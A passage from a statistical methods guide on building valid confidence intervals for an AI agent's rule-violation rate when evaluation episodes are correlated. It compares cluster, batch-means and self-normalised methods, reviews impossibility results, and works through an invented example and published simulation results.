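With no violations, the formula for n* divides zero by zero, so Graubard and Korn's method uses n instead, which treats all trials as independent. They warned about this with an example that Ashley and colleagues quote. In their example, every unit is positive in 10% of clusters, and no unit is positive in the rest. A sample of ten clusters with 100 units each has a 35% chance of containing no positives. When that happens, the upper limit is 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%.

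Ashley and colleagues at the US Government Accountability Office found the same failure when they simulated audit samples. In an inefficient stratified design, they traced areas of serious undercoverage to samples with an observed rate of exactly 0 or 1. Franco and colleagues set aside samples with an estimated variance of zero, so their favourable results for the Wilson interval don't cover this case.

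The evaluator therefore has to supply the ICC. With an effective sample size of n*, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate p at which (1 − p) to the power n* equals 5%, or

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n*).

For 25 environments with 40 clean episodes each, the bound depends on the ICC as follows.

| Assumed ICC | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.05 | 339 | 0.88% |
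| 0.1 | 204 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 114 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 49 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 25 | 11.3% |

(Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% in the upper tail, so it gives 0.37%, 3.2% and 13.7% for ICCs of 0, 0.2 and 1.)

When violations are rare, the ICC is close to the probability that, given one violation, another episode in the same environment also contains one. The exact probability is p + ICC × (1 − p), where p is the violation rate. To choose a value for the ICC, an evaluator can estimate this probability from a similar evaluation where violations did occur, though a different agent may fail in a different pattern.

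The design effect describes variance, whereas a zero count depends on the chance of seeing nothing, so it isn't obvious that an effective sample size gives a valid bound here. A direct calculation supports it in this example. Let X be the number of violations in one environment with m episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the chance that X is above zero is at least the square of its mean divided by the mean of its square:

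P(X > 0) ≥ mp / [1 + (m − 1)(p + ICC × (1 − p))].

With m = 40 and an ICC of 0.2, the right-hand side is 40p/(8.8 + 31.2p). The chance that none of the 25 environments has a violation is therefore at most 5% once p reaches 2.7%, however the violations are distributed within environments. The upper bound of 2.6% from the effective sample size is close to this worst case. Assuming a specific model can give a much lower bound. For example, the beta-binomial model, in which environments' violation rates follow a beta distribution, gives 1.2%.

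A single run of one agent has the same problem. In the two-state chain, a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours gives an effective sample size of 250 for 1,000 episodes, and so an upper bound of 1.2%. The exact bound for that chain is 0.75%, because the probability of a zero count depends on how often spells of violations start, not on how long they last. At a correlation of 0.9, the bound from the effective sample size is 5.5% and the exact bound is 3.0%. We can't estimate the correlation from a run without violations.

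### Treating each environment as one trial

An evaluator who can't defend any value for the ICC can still rely on the environments being independent. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen environment produces at least one violation in its 40 episodes. The share of episodes with a violation is 0 in an environment without violations and at most 1 in any other, so the average share over all environments, which is the violation rate p, can't exceed q.

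The number of environments with a violation is binomial, with 25 trials and probability q, however correlated the runs within each environment are. If none of the 25 has a violation, the 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. The same bound applies to p, because p can't exceed q. This matches the last row of the table, for an ICC of 1.

Pooled medical testing, in which a laboratory tests a mixture of samples from several people, uses a related step. *Improved Confidence Intervals of a Small Probability from Pooled Testing with Misclassification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) derives an interval for the prevalence of a rare disease by converting an interval for the chance that a group tests positive. If the 40 episodes in an environment were independent with the same violation rate p, the chance of at least one violation in that environment would be q = 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰, and an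 upper bound of 11.3% on q would become 0.30% for p. Both calculations use the same data on the environments, and their answers differ only because they make different assumptions about the episodes within each environment.

The two rates are related by

p = q × s,

where s is the average share of violating episodes in environments that have any. The cluster-level bound sets s to its maximum of 1. It is exact when violations are all-or-none, for example if an exposed password leads the agent to break the rule in every episode where it exists. With a true rate of 11.3%, 25 such environments would all be clean 5% of the time, so a lower bound would fail too often. If affected environments typically have violations in a quarter of their episodes, the rate that the data can exclude is 2.8%, and 11.3% is conservative by a factor of four.

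The bound quickly becomes less useful as more environments have violations. It is 17.6% with one affected environment out of 25 and about 50% with eight, and a 50% bound is useless when the observed rate is 4%. By then the differences between environments can be used to estimate an effective sample size, and a binomial interval based on that estimate is usually more helpful.

Even the cautious bound assumes that the environments are independent and representative. If the 25 environments come from five software templates and share those templates' weaknesses, there are only five independent units and the bound is 45%. If a common shock could suppress violations in the whole evaluation, there is only one unit and the bound is 95%. When environments differ in size, the bound applies to the rate in a randomly chosen environment, not to the pooled rate across episodes. If the grader catches only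 80% of violations, the bound must be divided by 0.8, which raises the bound for 25 independent environments from 11.3% to 14.1%.

### More episodes or more environments

The next table gives the 95% upper bound after a clean result for several designs.

| Design | Independent episodes | ICC of 0.2 | No assumption within environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 environments × 40 episodes | 0.30% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
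| 25 environments × 400 episodes | 0.03% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| 100 environments × 10 episodes | 0.30% | 0.84% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 environments × 1 episode | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

Running ten times as many episodes in the same 25 environments barely changes the bound at an ICC of 0.2 and doesn't change the bound that requires no assumption. If an environment with a dangerous flaw isn't among the 25, it stays untested no matter how many episodes are run in the others. Spreading the original 1,000 episodes over 100 environments lowers the first bound by a factor of about three and the second by a factor of about four.

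Extra episodes do help find rare violations in the environments already built. If the agent breaks the rule in 1% of episodes in some environment, 40 episodes have a 33% chance of containing at least one violation, and 400 have a 98% chance. Extra episodes also tighten the bound for a fixed benchmark, where the target is the average rate in these 25 environments. The first column of the table then applies, provided episodes are independent given the environment. It holds even if the environments have different rates, because for a given average, seeing no violations is most likely when all the rates are equal.

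For a claim about new environments, an evaluator can often save money by running fewer episodes in each. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* makes this point about surveys, where smaller clusters partly make up for a smaller total sample. At an ICC of 0.2, cutting the episodes per environment from 40 to 20 raises the bound only from 2.6% to 2.8%. The evaluator could spend the savings on more environments, since a low bound may require many. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, without assuming anything about correlation within environments, takes 299 independent, representative environments with no violation in any of them.

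## What no method can guarantee when the dependence is unknown

Batch means and self-normalised intervals need correlation to fade along the run, and cluster methods need independent groups. An evaluator who can assume neither cannot get an interval that is both valid and narrow enough to be useful.

### A shift that every trial shares

In the earlier example, an agent's violation rate averages 4% over all reasonable grader prompts, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between prompts. If the evaluator picks a prompt that adds 2 points, each episode has a 6% chance of counting as a violation. An agent that averages 6%, graded with a prompt that doesn't shift the rate, would produce scores with exactly the same probabilities, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases.

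An interval based on differences within the evaluation therefore narrows as the run gets longer, while the error from the prompt stays the same.

| Episodes | Standard error estimated within the run (points) | Actual standard error (points) | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 2.05 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 1.96 | 5% |

(These figures assume that the episodes are otherwise independent and that the errors follow a bell curve.)

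For scores of 0 and 1, one interval is valid under any dependence. The observed rate can't be negative, and its average over repeats of the evaluation is the true rate p, so it can exceed 40 times p in at most 2.5% of repeats. An observed rate of 4% therefore gives a lower limit of 0.1%. Applying the same argument to the rate of clean episodes gives an upper limit of 97.6%. The resulting 95% interval, from 0.1% to 97.6%, doesn't depend on the number of episodes.

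No method can raise the lower limit without an assumption. If a fault affects one evaluation in 40 and causes violations in 4% of its episodes, and all other evaluations have no violations, the true rate is 0.1%. An evaluation with the fault would still show a rate of about 4%.

### One block of unknown dependence

Kojevnikov and Song (2023), in *Some Impossibility Results for Inference with Cluster Dependence with Large Clusters*, studied trials that share the same expected score and fall into independent blocks, with unknown dependence within each block. A useful test of that expected score should keep its false-alarm rate below a chosen level and become certain to reject a wrong value as the number of trials grows. They proved that no test can do both if all the trials form a single block, for any false-alarm rate below 50%.

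Suppose a test of the value 4% reliably rejects it whenever the true rate is higher and there is no common shock. An upward shock to an agent with a true rate of 4% produces the same data, so the test also rejects 4% in that case, even though it is the true value. If shocks are large and equally likely to go up or down, this happens in about half of all evaluations, which explains the 50%.

Testing is impossible only if there is no known limit on how much the correlation inflates the variance. Formally, the theorem covers any family of processes that includes normally distributed data with a very weak shock, one that gives any two of the n trials a correlation of at most 1/n. But such weak shocks alone can't make testing impossible, because they at most double the variance of the average, and an evaluator could allow for that by making the naive interval √2 times as wide.

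A weak shock shared by all trials shows why the variance is so hard to estimate. With 1,000 trials, a correlation of 0.001 between every pair doubles the variance of the average and lowers the naive interval's coverage from 95% to 83%. But it reduces the spread of the trials around their average by only 0.1%, far too little to detect. The shock mainly shifts the average, and we can't estimate the variance of an average from a single value of it.

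Kojevnikov and Song use this to prove that a consistent estimator of the long-run variance exists if and only if the sum of the squares of the blocks' shares of the data approaches zero as the data grow. With 25 equal environments, the sum is 25 × 0.04², or 0.04, and it falls as the evaluator adds more environments of the same size. If one environment always supplies half of the episodes, the sum stays above 0.25 however many small environments the evaluator adds, and no estimator can converge to the true variance.

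A valid interval requires less than this. Kojevnikov and Song prove that two large independent blocks are enough to test the mean if the block averages are approximately normal. Their proof uses Ibragimov and Müller's t interval, in which the unknown variance cancels.

Using independent blocks widens the interval. If the evaluator gives each half of the 1,000 episodes its own independently chosen grader prompt, there are only two blocks, and the 95% interval averages about plus or minus 15 percentage points. With ten prompts and 100 episodes for each, it averages plus or minus 1.9 points.

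The result on variance also extends to networks, in which a link joins any two episodes that may depend on each other. If a fixed share of all episodes are linked to one another, as under a common shock, no method can consistently estimate the long-run variance here either. One episode with many links need not cause this problem. For example, a final episode that summarises the output of 999 independent ones depends on all of them, but the evaluator can drop it and analyse the rest.

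### Random subsampling and its hidden limit

Two earlier papers, *Ordering-Free Inference from Locally Dependent Data* (Song, 2016) and *Dependence-Robust Inference Using Resampled Statistics* (Leung, 2020), appear to contradict the impossibility theorem because their tests require no information about which observations depend on each other. To compute Leung's simplest interval, the evaluator makes about √n random draws, with replacement, from the n trials and averages their scores. The margin on either side of this average is 1.96 times the standard deviation of all n scores, divided by the square root of the number of draws.

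For 1,000 episodes with a 4% violation rate, this means drawing 32 episodes and getting an interval of plus or minus 6.8 percentage points. The interval's centre depends on which episodes are drawn, and there is a 27% chance that none of the 32 contains a violation. Two evaluators can therefore get different intervals from the same data, though Song describes a way to remove this randomness by combining many draws. The width shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

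The method adds so much known error that the unknown error hardly matters. The interval's centre differs from the true rate because the random draw adds error, with a standard error of 3.5 points, and because the average of all 1,000 episodes also differs from the true rate. With 25 environments and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, that average has a standard error of 1.84 points. Coverage would then be about 92% if the total error were normally distributed, but the normal approximation is poor with so few expected violations.

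Leung assumes that the error of the full average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and notes that large clusters with strong dependence can violate this assumption. Song assumes that a common shock doesn't change the expected score. If the grader prompt shifts every score, as in the table above, the interval has about 91% coverage with 1,000 episodes because it is wide relative to the shift. With a million episodes, coverage is only about 45%.

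Kojevnikov and Song reply that these assumptions keep the long-run variance bounded, whereas their theorem allows it to be arbitrarily large. The results are therefore compatible. An evaluator who knew an upper limit on that variance could use the limit in the usual formula.

The number of draws acts much like such a limit. Using 32 draws instead of 1,000 trials widens the naive interval as much as a design effect of 31 would, so the interval is reliable only if the true design effect is well below 31. Leung discusses another test, suggested by Eric Auerbach, that divides the error of the average by an arbitrary growing number, but rejects it for practical use because choosing that number amounts to choosing the standard error.

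### Correlation that barely fades

Knowing the order of the trials helps only if the run is long compared with the span over which trials depend on each other. The theorems behind batch means and self-normalised intervals hold for a fixed process as the run length goes to infinity. The run length needed therefore depends on the process, and no single length is enough for all processes.

Preinerstorfer and Pötscher (2013), in *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, studied normally distributed series of any fixed length in which each value's deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. They proved that as ρ approaches 1, the chance of rejecting the true mean approaches 1, so the coverage of the corresponding confidence interval approaches 0. When ρ is very close to 1, the whole run stays near a single value, which may be far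 from the mean. The values hardly differ from one another, so the estimated variance is close to zero and the interval is very narrow.

This holds for any fixed multiplier, however large, and for the Bartlett estimate with any bandwidth, so it also applies to the self-normalised interval. Preinerstorfer and Pötscher extend the argument to a broad class of variance estimates, including the one used in batch means.

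The same problem arises when each score is 0 or 1. For the two-state chain with a violation rate of 4%, the table shows how often 1,000 episodes contain no violations. When that happens, batch means and the self-normalised interval both give an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so their coverage can't exceed the figure in the last column.

| Correlation between neighbours | Average length of a spell of violations | Chance of no violations | Highest possible coverage |
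|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 episodes | 2% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 104 episodes | 64% | 36% |
| 0.999 | 1,042 episodes | 92% | 8% |

The negative result holds if the evaluator must allow for every stationary process of Preinerstorfer and Pötscher's simple type, or even just for a sequence of processes whose correlations all approach 1. If the evaluator can set a limit on ρ, a larger multiplier restores coverage, but it may have to be much larger. In a run of 1,000 with ten blocks, the batch-means standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.7 at ρ = 0.99 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.999, so the multiplier has to grow by at least roughly these factors.

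Preinerstorfer and Pötscher consider such a limit untenable in economics, where near-permanent shocks are a standard concern. Someone evaluating an agent can sometimes enforce one, for example by wiping the agent's memory and files every 50 episodes so that nothing in them can carry over for longer than that.

Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2016), in *Controlling the Size of Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, studied when larger critical values are enough without such a limit. They are never enough for the mean of a stationary series. If the series instead starts from a given value, a large enough critical value always exists, although the standard ones are still too small. This result requires the expected score to be constant from the first trial, which may not be true of an agent that starts with an empty memory.

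Comparisons within a run are easier. Suppose an agent uses two tools in random order and the evaluator wants to estimate the difference between their violation rates. A near-permanent shift affects both tools equally, so it cancels out of the difference. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer prove that for most designs of this kind, some critical value controls the error rate under any stationary correlation. Strict alternation between the tools is an exception, because a correlation near −1 between neighbouring episodes produces the same pattern as a difference between odd and even episodes.

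### Long memory

Correlation can also fade steadily but so slowly that the long-run variance is infinite. For example, an agent might write many notes that last a few episodes and a few that last for thousands, so no single time span describes its memory. Longla and Peligrad (2018), in *New robust confidence intervals for the mean under dependence*, define long-range dependence as the case where n times the variance of the average of n observations grows without limit.

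The Hurst index H, which lies between 1/2 and 1, measures the strength of long memory. Ignoring slowly varying factors, the standard error of the average shrinks in proportion to n^(H − 1). At H = 0.8, halving the standard error takes 32 times as many trials, compared with four times as many under short memory.

The self-normalised ratio still converges to a limiting distribution, but this distribution depends on the unknown H, as Bai, Taqqu and Zhang (2018) point out in *A unified approach to self-normalized block sampling*, so the multiplier 6.74 is wrong. In fractional Brownian motion, a standard long-memory model, the squared normaliser at H = 0.8 averages 0.047 times the variance it should reflect, instead of the usual 1/6. Relative to the actual error, the interval is therefore only about half as wide as under short memory, and a longer run doesn't correct this.

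Bai and colleagues instead obtain the multiplier from the data. They calculate the self-normalised ratio in every window of b consecutive trials, using the overall average in place of the true mean, and take the multiplier from the distribution of these ratios. They prove that this works for many processes with short or long memory, provided that as the run grows, b also grows but its share of the run shrinks to zero. Some long-memory processes need stricter limits on b.

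In simulations of a long-memory normal series with 500 values, one-sided 90% intervals had coverage of 90% and 91% with windows of 22 values. Doubling the window length lowered both figures to 87.5%. Coverage therefore depends on the window length, which the evaluator has to choose.

Rare violations can also make the upper limit on the violation rate infinite. With a 4% violation rate and windows of 32 episodes, more than a quarter of the windows contain no violation even when episodes are independent. In those windows the normaliser is zero and the ratio is minus infinity. A finite 95% upper limit needs windows of at least 74 episodes, and longer ones if violations cluster. If windows are about √n episodes long, where n is the total number of episodes, this requires roughly 5,500 episodes.

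Longla and Peligrad propose another interval, which weights the trials at random and, like Leung's, adds enough known noise to outweigh the unknown error. It requires a stationary process whose average converges to its mean, with a variance that approaches zero. The evaluator must also choose how much noise to add based on how fast that variance shrinks. Longla and Peligrad warn that very long memory may require a very large sample.

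### Drift in the true rate

All of these results assume a constant expected score. If the rate drifts, the average describes a mixture of rates.

Suppose the violation rate rises steadily from 2% to 6% over 1,000 otherwise independent episodes. Batch means with ten blocks gives an interval of about 2.4% to 5.6% on average. This interval is slightly too wide for the average rate during the run, because the drift makes the block averages differ more. It is misleading for the agent's current rate, which is 6%. To estimate next month's rate, the evaluator would need an assumption about how fast the rate can change.

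Drift and strong correlation can look the same within a single run. If an agent follows a rule for 600 episodes and then violates it in most of the remaining 400, it may have changed permanently, or it may be in a long spell of violations that will end. A long-run rate exists only in the second case, and estimating it would take a much longer run.

Statistical tests for a trend can't reliably settle the question. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2017), in *Further Results on Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests*, found that many current trend tests produce far too many false alarms when the series is stationary but may be strongly correlated. No critical value controls the false-alarm rate of these tests if the series could be any stationary process in which each value depends on the previous two. Records of when the agent's memory or software changed are better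 evidence, and the evaluator can analyse the run separately before and after a known change.

### Shuffled trials

Suppose the evaluator shuffles 1,000 scores, 40 of them violations, and doesn't keep the original order. Every arrangement of those violations is then equally likely, so the shuffled list contains no more information than the count, 40 out of 1,000.

Shuffling spreads the correlation evenly over all pairs, which leaves the data as a single block of unknown dependence. If the design effect is D, any two positions in the shuffled list have a correlation of (D − 1)/(n − 1). For the two-state chain with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, D is 4 and every pair has a correlation of 0.003. A common shock also correlates all pairs equally.

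Batch means with ten blocks then has about 71% coverage. For 25 environments with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, shuffling lowers its coverage to about 53%, slightly below the self-normalised interval's. Song explains that standard bootstrap and subsampling methods fail for a similar reason. They have to reproduce the dependence in the data, which is impossible without knowing which observations are related.

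Randomising the order of tasks before the run is often sensible because it prevents a temporary server problem from affecting only one kind of task. But it also spreads each environment's episodes over the whole run, so blocks of consecutive episodes share environments and are no longer independent. The evaluator should save both the running order and the environment of each episode.

### The least an evaluator must know

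To get a useful interval without putting a number on the strength of the dependence, the evaluator must know at least one of these:

- **An order in which correlation fades.** The expected rate must be constant along the run, and correlation must largely disappear within a small part of it. For batch means, that part is one block.
- **At least two independent groups.** The group averages must be approximately normal around the same rate, and no group may depend on another through a shared memory, server or prompt that matters for the target.

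The scores alone can't establish either condition, so the evaluator has to rely on how the evaluation works. The evaluator can often design it to meet the second condition, for example by running five fresh copies of the agent, each with its own memory, environments and grader prompt. The t interval is also far narrower with five groups than with two. If all five copies use the same version of the agent software, the interval is for that version's violation rate.

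## One set of 1,000 agent episodes analysed by each method

The data in this example are invented. An agent works through ten simulated environments one after another, with 100 episodes in each. Nothing carries over from one episode to the next. The ten environments are a random sample from a large population of similar ones, and the evaluator wants to estimate the violation rate across that population.

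The episodes contain 50 violations, a rate of 5.0%. Each environment has 100 episodes, so its number of violations is also its violation rate in percent, and the average environment has five violations.

| Environment | Violations | Difference from 5 | Squared | Running count minus steady pace | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | 16 | −3 | 9 |
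| 4 | 14 | 9 | 81 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 0 | −5 | 25 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| 9 | 1 | −4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 0 | 208 | | 112 |

The first total of squares, 208, determines the cluster and ten-block intervals. The second, 112, determines the self-normalised interval.

### Naive and clustered standard errors

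The naive standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.689 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a half-width of 1.35 points and an interval from 3.6% to 6.4%.

Miller's clustered formula adds the squared deviations of the single scores, which sum to 47.5, to the products of deviations for pairs of episodes in the same environment, which sum to 160.5. The clustered variance is (47.5 + 160.5)/1,000², or 0.000208. Its square root is 1.442 points, so the half-width is 1.96 × 1.442 = 2.83 points.

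This still lacks the two corrections for having few clusters, which here multiply the variance by 10/9 and set the interval's half-width to 2.262 standard errors. The batch means method applies both automatically.

### Whole environments as blocks

Treating each environment as one block gives ten rates with a standard deviation of √(208/9), or 4.81 points. The standard error is 4.81/√10 = 1.520 points, and the half-width is 2.262 × 1.520 = 3.44 points. The interval runs from 1.6% to 8.4%, more than 2.5 times as wide as the naive interval.

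This interval requires independent environments whose rates are roughly normal around a common value. In *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, Nugent and Kleinman (2021) simulated two-arm trials with as few as ten clusters in total. A t test on the cluster averages had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5% in every setting. But their simulated outcomes were normally distributed, and the ten counts here are skewed.

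One environment accounts for 81 of the 208. Without that environment, the rate would be 4.0% and the half-width 2.95 points. A Wilson interval suits skewed counts better. With Graubard and Korn's adjusted effective sample size of about 155, it runs from 2.5% to 9.7%.

Merging neighbouring environments gives five blocks of 200 episodes, with 11, 15, 3, 17 and 4 violations. Their rates are 5.5%, 7.5%, 1.5%, 8.5% and 2.0%, and the squared differences from their mean of 5.0% sum to 40. The standard deviation is √(40/4) = 3.16 points, the standard error is 3.16/√5 = 1.414, and the half-width is 2.776 × 1.414 = 3.93 points.

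Two blocks of 500 have 29 and 21 violations, or rates of 5.8% and 4.2%. The standard error is 0.8 points, the smallest so far apart from the naive one, because the two rates happen to be similar. But the multiplier for one degree of freedom is 12.71, so the half-width is 10.2 points. Glynn and Iglehart's theorem applies to two blocks as well as ten, so the interval from −5.2% to 15.2% may be valid, but it's too wide to be useful here.

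Blocks should not cut through environments. Suppose the evaluator uses eight blocks of 125 episodes and the violations within each environment are evenly spaced. The blocks then have 4.25, 7.25, 11, 6.5, 1.5, 10, 6.25 and 3.25 violations (fractions come from the even spacing), and the half-width falls to 2.16 points because mixing environments within blocks averages out some of the differences between them. The block length should also divide the run evenly. The textbook recipe in *The Batch Means Method* leaves out the remaining observations, so blocks of 150 would drop the tenth environment.

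### How a correlation of 0.04 widens the interval

The design effect is the ratio of the corrected clustered variance to the naive one:

1.520²/0.689² = 2.311/0.475 = 4.9.

The effective sample size is 1,000/4.87, or about 206 episodes. Solving the design-effect formula for the intraclass correlation gives

ICC = (4.87 − 1)/(100 − 1) = 0.04.

*Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, on Australian general practice, uses the same conversion.

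Even a correlation of 0.04 more than doubles the standard error here, because each episode shares its environment with 99 others. This correlation means that if one episode contains a violation, another episode in the same environment has about a 9% chance of containing one, instead of 5%. In Nugent and Kleinman's illustration, a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard error when each cluster has 1,000 observations.

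The ICC is small mainly because individual scores, which are either 0 or 1, vary so much. The environments' underlying rates still differ a lot for an average of 5%, with an estimated standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points.

Ten environments are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If their rates were normally distributed, the total of 208 would be compatible at the 95% level with design effects from about 2.3 to 16, or ICCs from about 0.01 to 0.15. The t multiplier allows for this uncertainty.

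For the average rate in these ten environments alone, the half-width would be about 1.3 points, close to the naive figure.

### The self-normalised interval depends on the order

For the self-normalised interval, we treat the ten environment rates as a series of ten observations. After four environments the agent has 26 violations, compared with 20 at a steady pace, so the count is 6 ahead. The squares of these leads and lags sum to 112, which gives

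V² = 112/10² = 1.12, and V = 1.058.

The half-width is 6.74 × 1.058/√10 = 2.26 points, about two-thirds of the ten-block figure.

Sorted from fewest to most violations, the same environments have counts of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 9, 11 and 14. The running count stays below a steady pace of 5 per environment until the last one, with differences of −5, −9, −13, −16, −18, −20, −19, −15, −9 and 0. The squares of these differences sum to 1,922, so V is √19.22 = 4.384, and the half-width is 9.34 points.

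Reordering the environments changes the series of running estimates behind V, which Shao calls a "forward scan", but leaves the counts, the overall rate and the ten-block interval the same. If the order is 3, 9, 0, 11, 1, 1, 14, 2, 3, 6, high and low counts offset each other and the half-width is only 1.78 points. Over all possible orders, the root mean square half-width is 4.16 points, so the original run happened to give a narrow interval.

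If the environments are independent, their order carries no information about the violation rate. Alphabetical order would be as legitimate as the running order, though it would probably give a different interval. In theory, any order fixed without regard to the results is acceptable, because the multiplier allows for this chance variation. Sorting by the number of violations breaks this rule, as does trying several orders and reporting the narrowest interval. Ordering by difficulty is also risky, because difficulty may be related to the violation rate.

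Randomising the order would prevent analysts from choosing it. *SLIM* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a related interval to fit economic models to very large datasets. Its algorithm repeatedly draws clusters at random and scales the interval by the path of the successive estimates, so the random draws set the order. In an evaluation with ten environments, however, two people who randomised separately could report quite different intervals from the same results. Using one block per environment avoids this, since the interval's half-width is 3.44 points in every order.

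Merging environments into blocks makes the interval depend on their order again, because the order determines which environments are grouped together. With the sorted list, five blocks give a half-width of 6.18 points instead of 3.93, and two blocks give 45.7 instead of 10.2. An evaluator with independent environments has no reason to merge them unless single environments are too small to give roughly normal rates.

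Ten observations are also few for a multiplier derived for an infinitely long run. Kutta and Shao note that for independent normal observations one can simulate the exact critical value for a small sample. For a single interval from ten such observations, the multiplier is about 7.0 instead of 6.74, which would widen the interval from 2.26 to 2.36 points. This correction is small compared with the effect of the order, but it doesn't allow for skewed counts.

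Using all 1,000 episodes doesn't solve the problem, because it adds points to the path but there are still only ten independent environments. If violations were evenly spaced within each environment, the half-widths would be 1.9 percentage points in the running order and 9.3 in the sorted order.

### Shuffling the episodes first

If the evaluator shuffles all 1,000 episodes and cuts the list into ten blocks of 100, each block will contain about ten episodes from every environment. The blocks average five violations each, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, whereas the standard deviation of the counts by environment is 4.8.

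The squared differences from five then sum to about 43 on average, instead of 208. The standard error is about √(43/9)/√10 = 0.69 points, almost the same as the naive figure. The half-width is about 2.262 × 0.69 = 1.56 points. If the true design effect is 4.9, this interval covers the true rate about 67% of the time, compared with 63% for the naive one.

As in the earlier shuffled examples, the correlation now runs between the blocks, so the differences between them don't reveal it.

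Shuffling can still test whether the environments' violation rates differ, if the evaluator kept the environment labels. If the rates were all the same, the real total of 208 would look like the totals from shuffled data. By the usual chi-squared approximation, fewer than one in 10,000 shuffles would produce a total that large, so the rates clearly differ.

### If the agent's state persists

Now suppose the agent keeps its memory and files as it moves from one environment to the next. The order in which the episodes run then matters, and the quantity to estimate is the agent's long-run violation rate. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources among the kinds of shared state that can make failures correlated.

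Neither the clustered formula nor the ten-block interval accounts for correlation between environments. As a rough check using the table at the start, multiplying each environment's difference from five by the next environment's gives products that sum to −87, and dividing by 208 gives a correlation of −0.42 between neighbours. Independent environments would give about −0.1 on average in a series this short, with a standard error of about 0.3. The data show no sign of positive carry-over, but they are too few to exclude it.

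With moderate carry-over, the true correlation between environments' rates might be 0.3 for neighbours, 0.09 for environments two steps apart, and so on. The variance estimate would then on average be 47% too low with ten blocks, 31% with five and 14% with two. In the self-normalised interval, V² would be 21% below the level on which the multiplier is based.

An evaluator who suspects carry-over therefore has a reason to prefer five blocks to ten, or to use the self-normalised interval with episodes in the order they were run. The self-normalised half-width of 2.26 points would still be narrow by chance, because with a true standard error of 1.52 points the method's half-width would average about 3.9 points in a long run. None of these intervals is reliable if the state might persist through most of the run.

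### The results side by side

The half-widths below all belong to the same measured rate of 5.0%.

| Method | Half-width (points) | Structure assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.35 | All 1,000 episodes are independent |
| Ten blocks after shuffling | about 1.56 | All 1,000 episodes are independent |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | 2.83 | Environments are independent, and there are many of them |
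| Ten blocks, one per environment | 3.44 | Environments are independent, with roughly normal rates |
| Five blocks | 3.93 | Averages over 200 consecutive episodes are nearly independent and roughly normal |
| Two blocks | 10.2 | Averages over 500 consecutive episodes are nearly independent and roughly normal |
| Self-normalised, running order | 2.26 | Correlation fades along the run, and the run is long |
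| Self-normalised, sorted by violations | 9.34 | No valid basis, because the order depends on the results |

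## Simulation experiments: how often the intervals contain the true rate

Most theorems about coverage apply in the limit of infinitely long runs. To estimate coverage at a realistic run length, researchers simulate thousands of datasets with a known true rate and count how often the interval contains it. With 2,000 simulated datasets and coverage near 95%, the estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

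### Monitoring a correlated series

Kutta and Shao compared their two 95% confidence sequences with earlier ones. In one set of experiments, each observation was a multiple of the previous one plus fresh normal noise, with a correlation between neighbours of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. They generated 2,000 series per setting and monitored each from observation 500 to 50,000. A series counted as covered only if every interval in that stretch contained the true value.

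The table gives their results for the mean. The last two columns are for an analyst who stops sampling once the interval's full width falls below 0.15 times the standard deviation of a single observation.

| Confidence sequence | Coverage throughout, independent data | Coverage throughout, correlation 0.6 | Coverage when stopped, correlation 0.6 | Median observations when stopped, correlation 0.6 |
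|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues (built for independent data) | 95.05% | 23.5% | 87.0% | 1,588 |
| Gnettner and Kirch (batch-means variance estimate) | 93.1% | 93.25% | 99.9% | 7,396 |
| Self-normalised, three-block | 94.75% | 94.75% | 100% | 13,177 |
| Self-normalised, forward | 95.2% | 94.25% | 99.9% | 14,689 |

The confidence sequence for independent data contains the true rate throughout the whole run far less often than it does at the stopping point. A correlation of 0.6 gives a design effect of 4, so at the median stopping time the interval extends about 1.5 true standard errors on either side of the average. A normally distributed average lies within that distance of the true rate about 87% of the time. But the interval has many more chances to miss the true rate during the roughly 48,400 observations that follow, and in most runs it eventually does. Ignoring correlation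 is therefore much more harmful for a team that monitors a violation rate continuously than for one that checks it once.

Coverage stayed close to 95% for both self-normalised sequences. Kutta and Shao also tried a skewed series, built from sums of squared normal variables, and burn-in periods of 250 and 1,000. Across all these settings, coverage for the mean ranged from 93.7% to 95.3%.

The coverage of Gnettner and Kirch's sequence is slightly too low, but this also happens with independent data, so the cause is probably noise in its variance estimate, which comes from only 22 blocks at observation 500. The three-block sequence has only 1.5 percentage points more coverage but needs 78% more observations.

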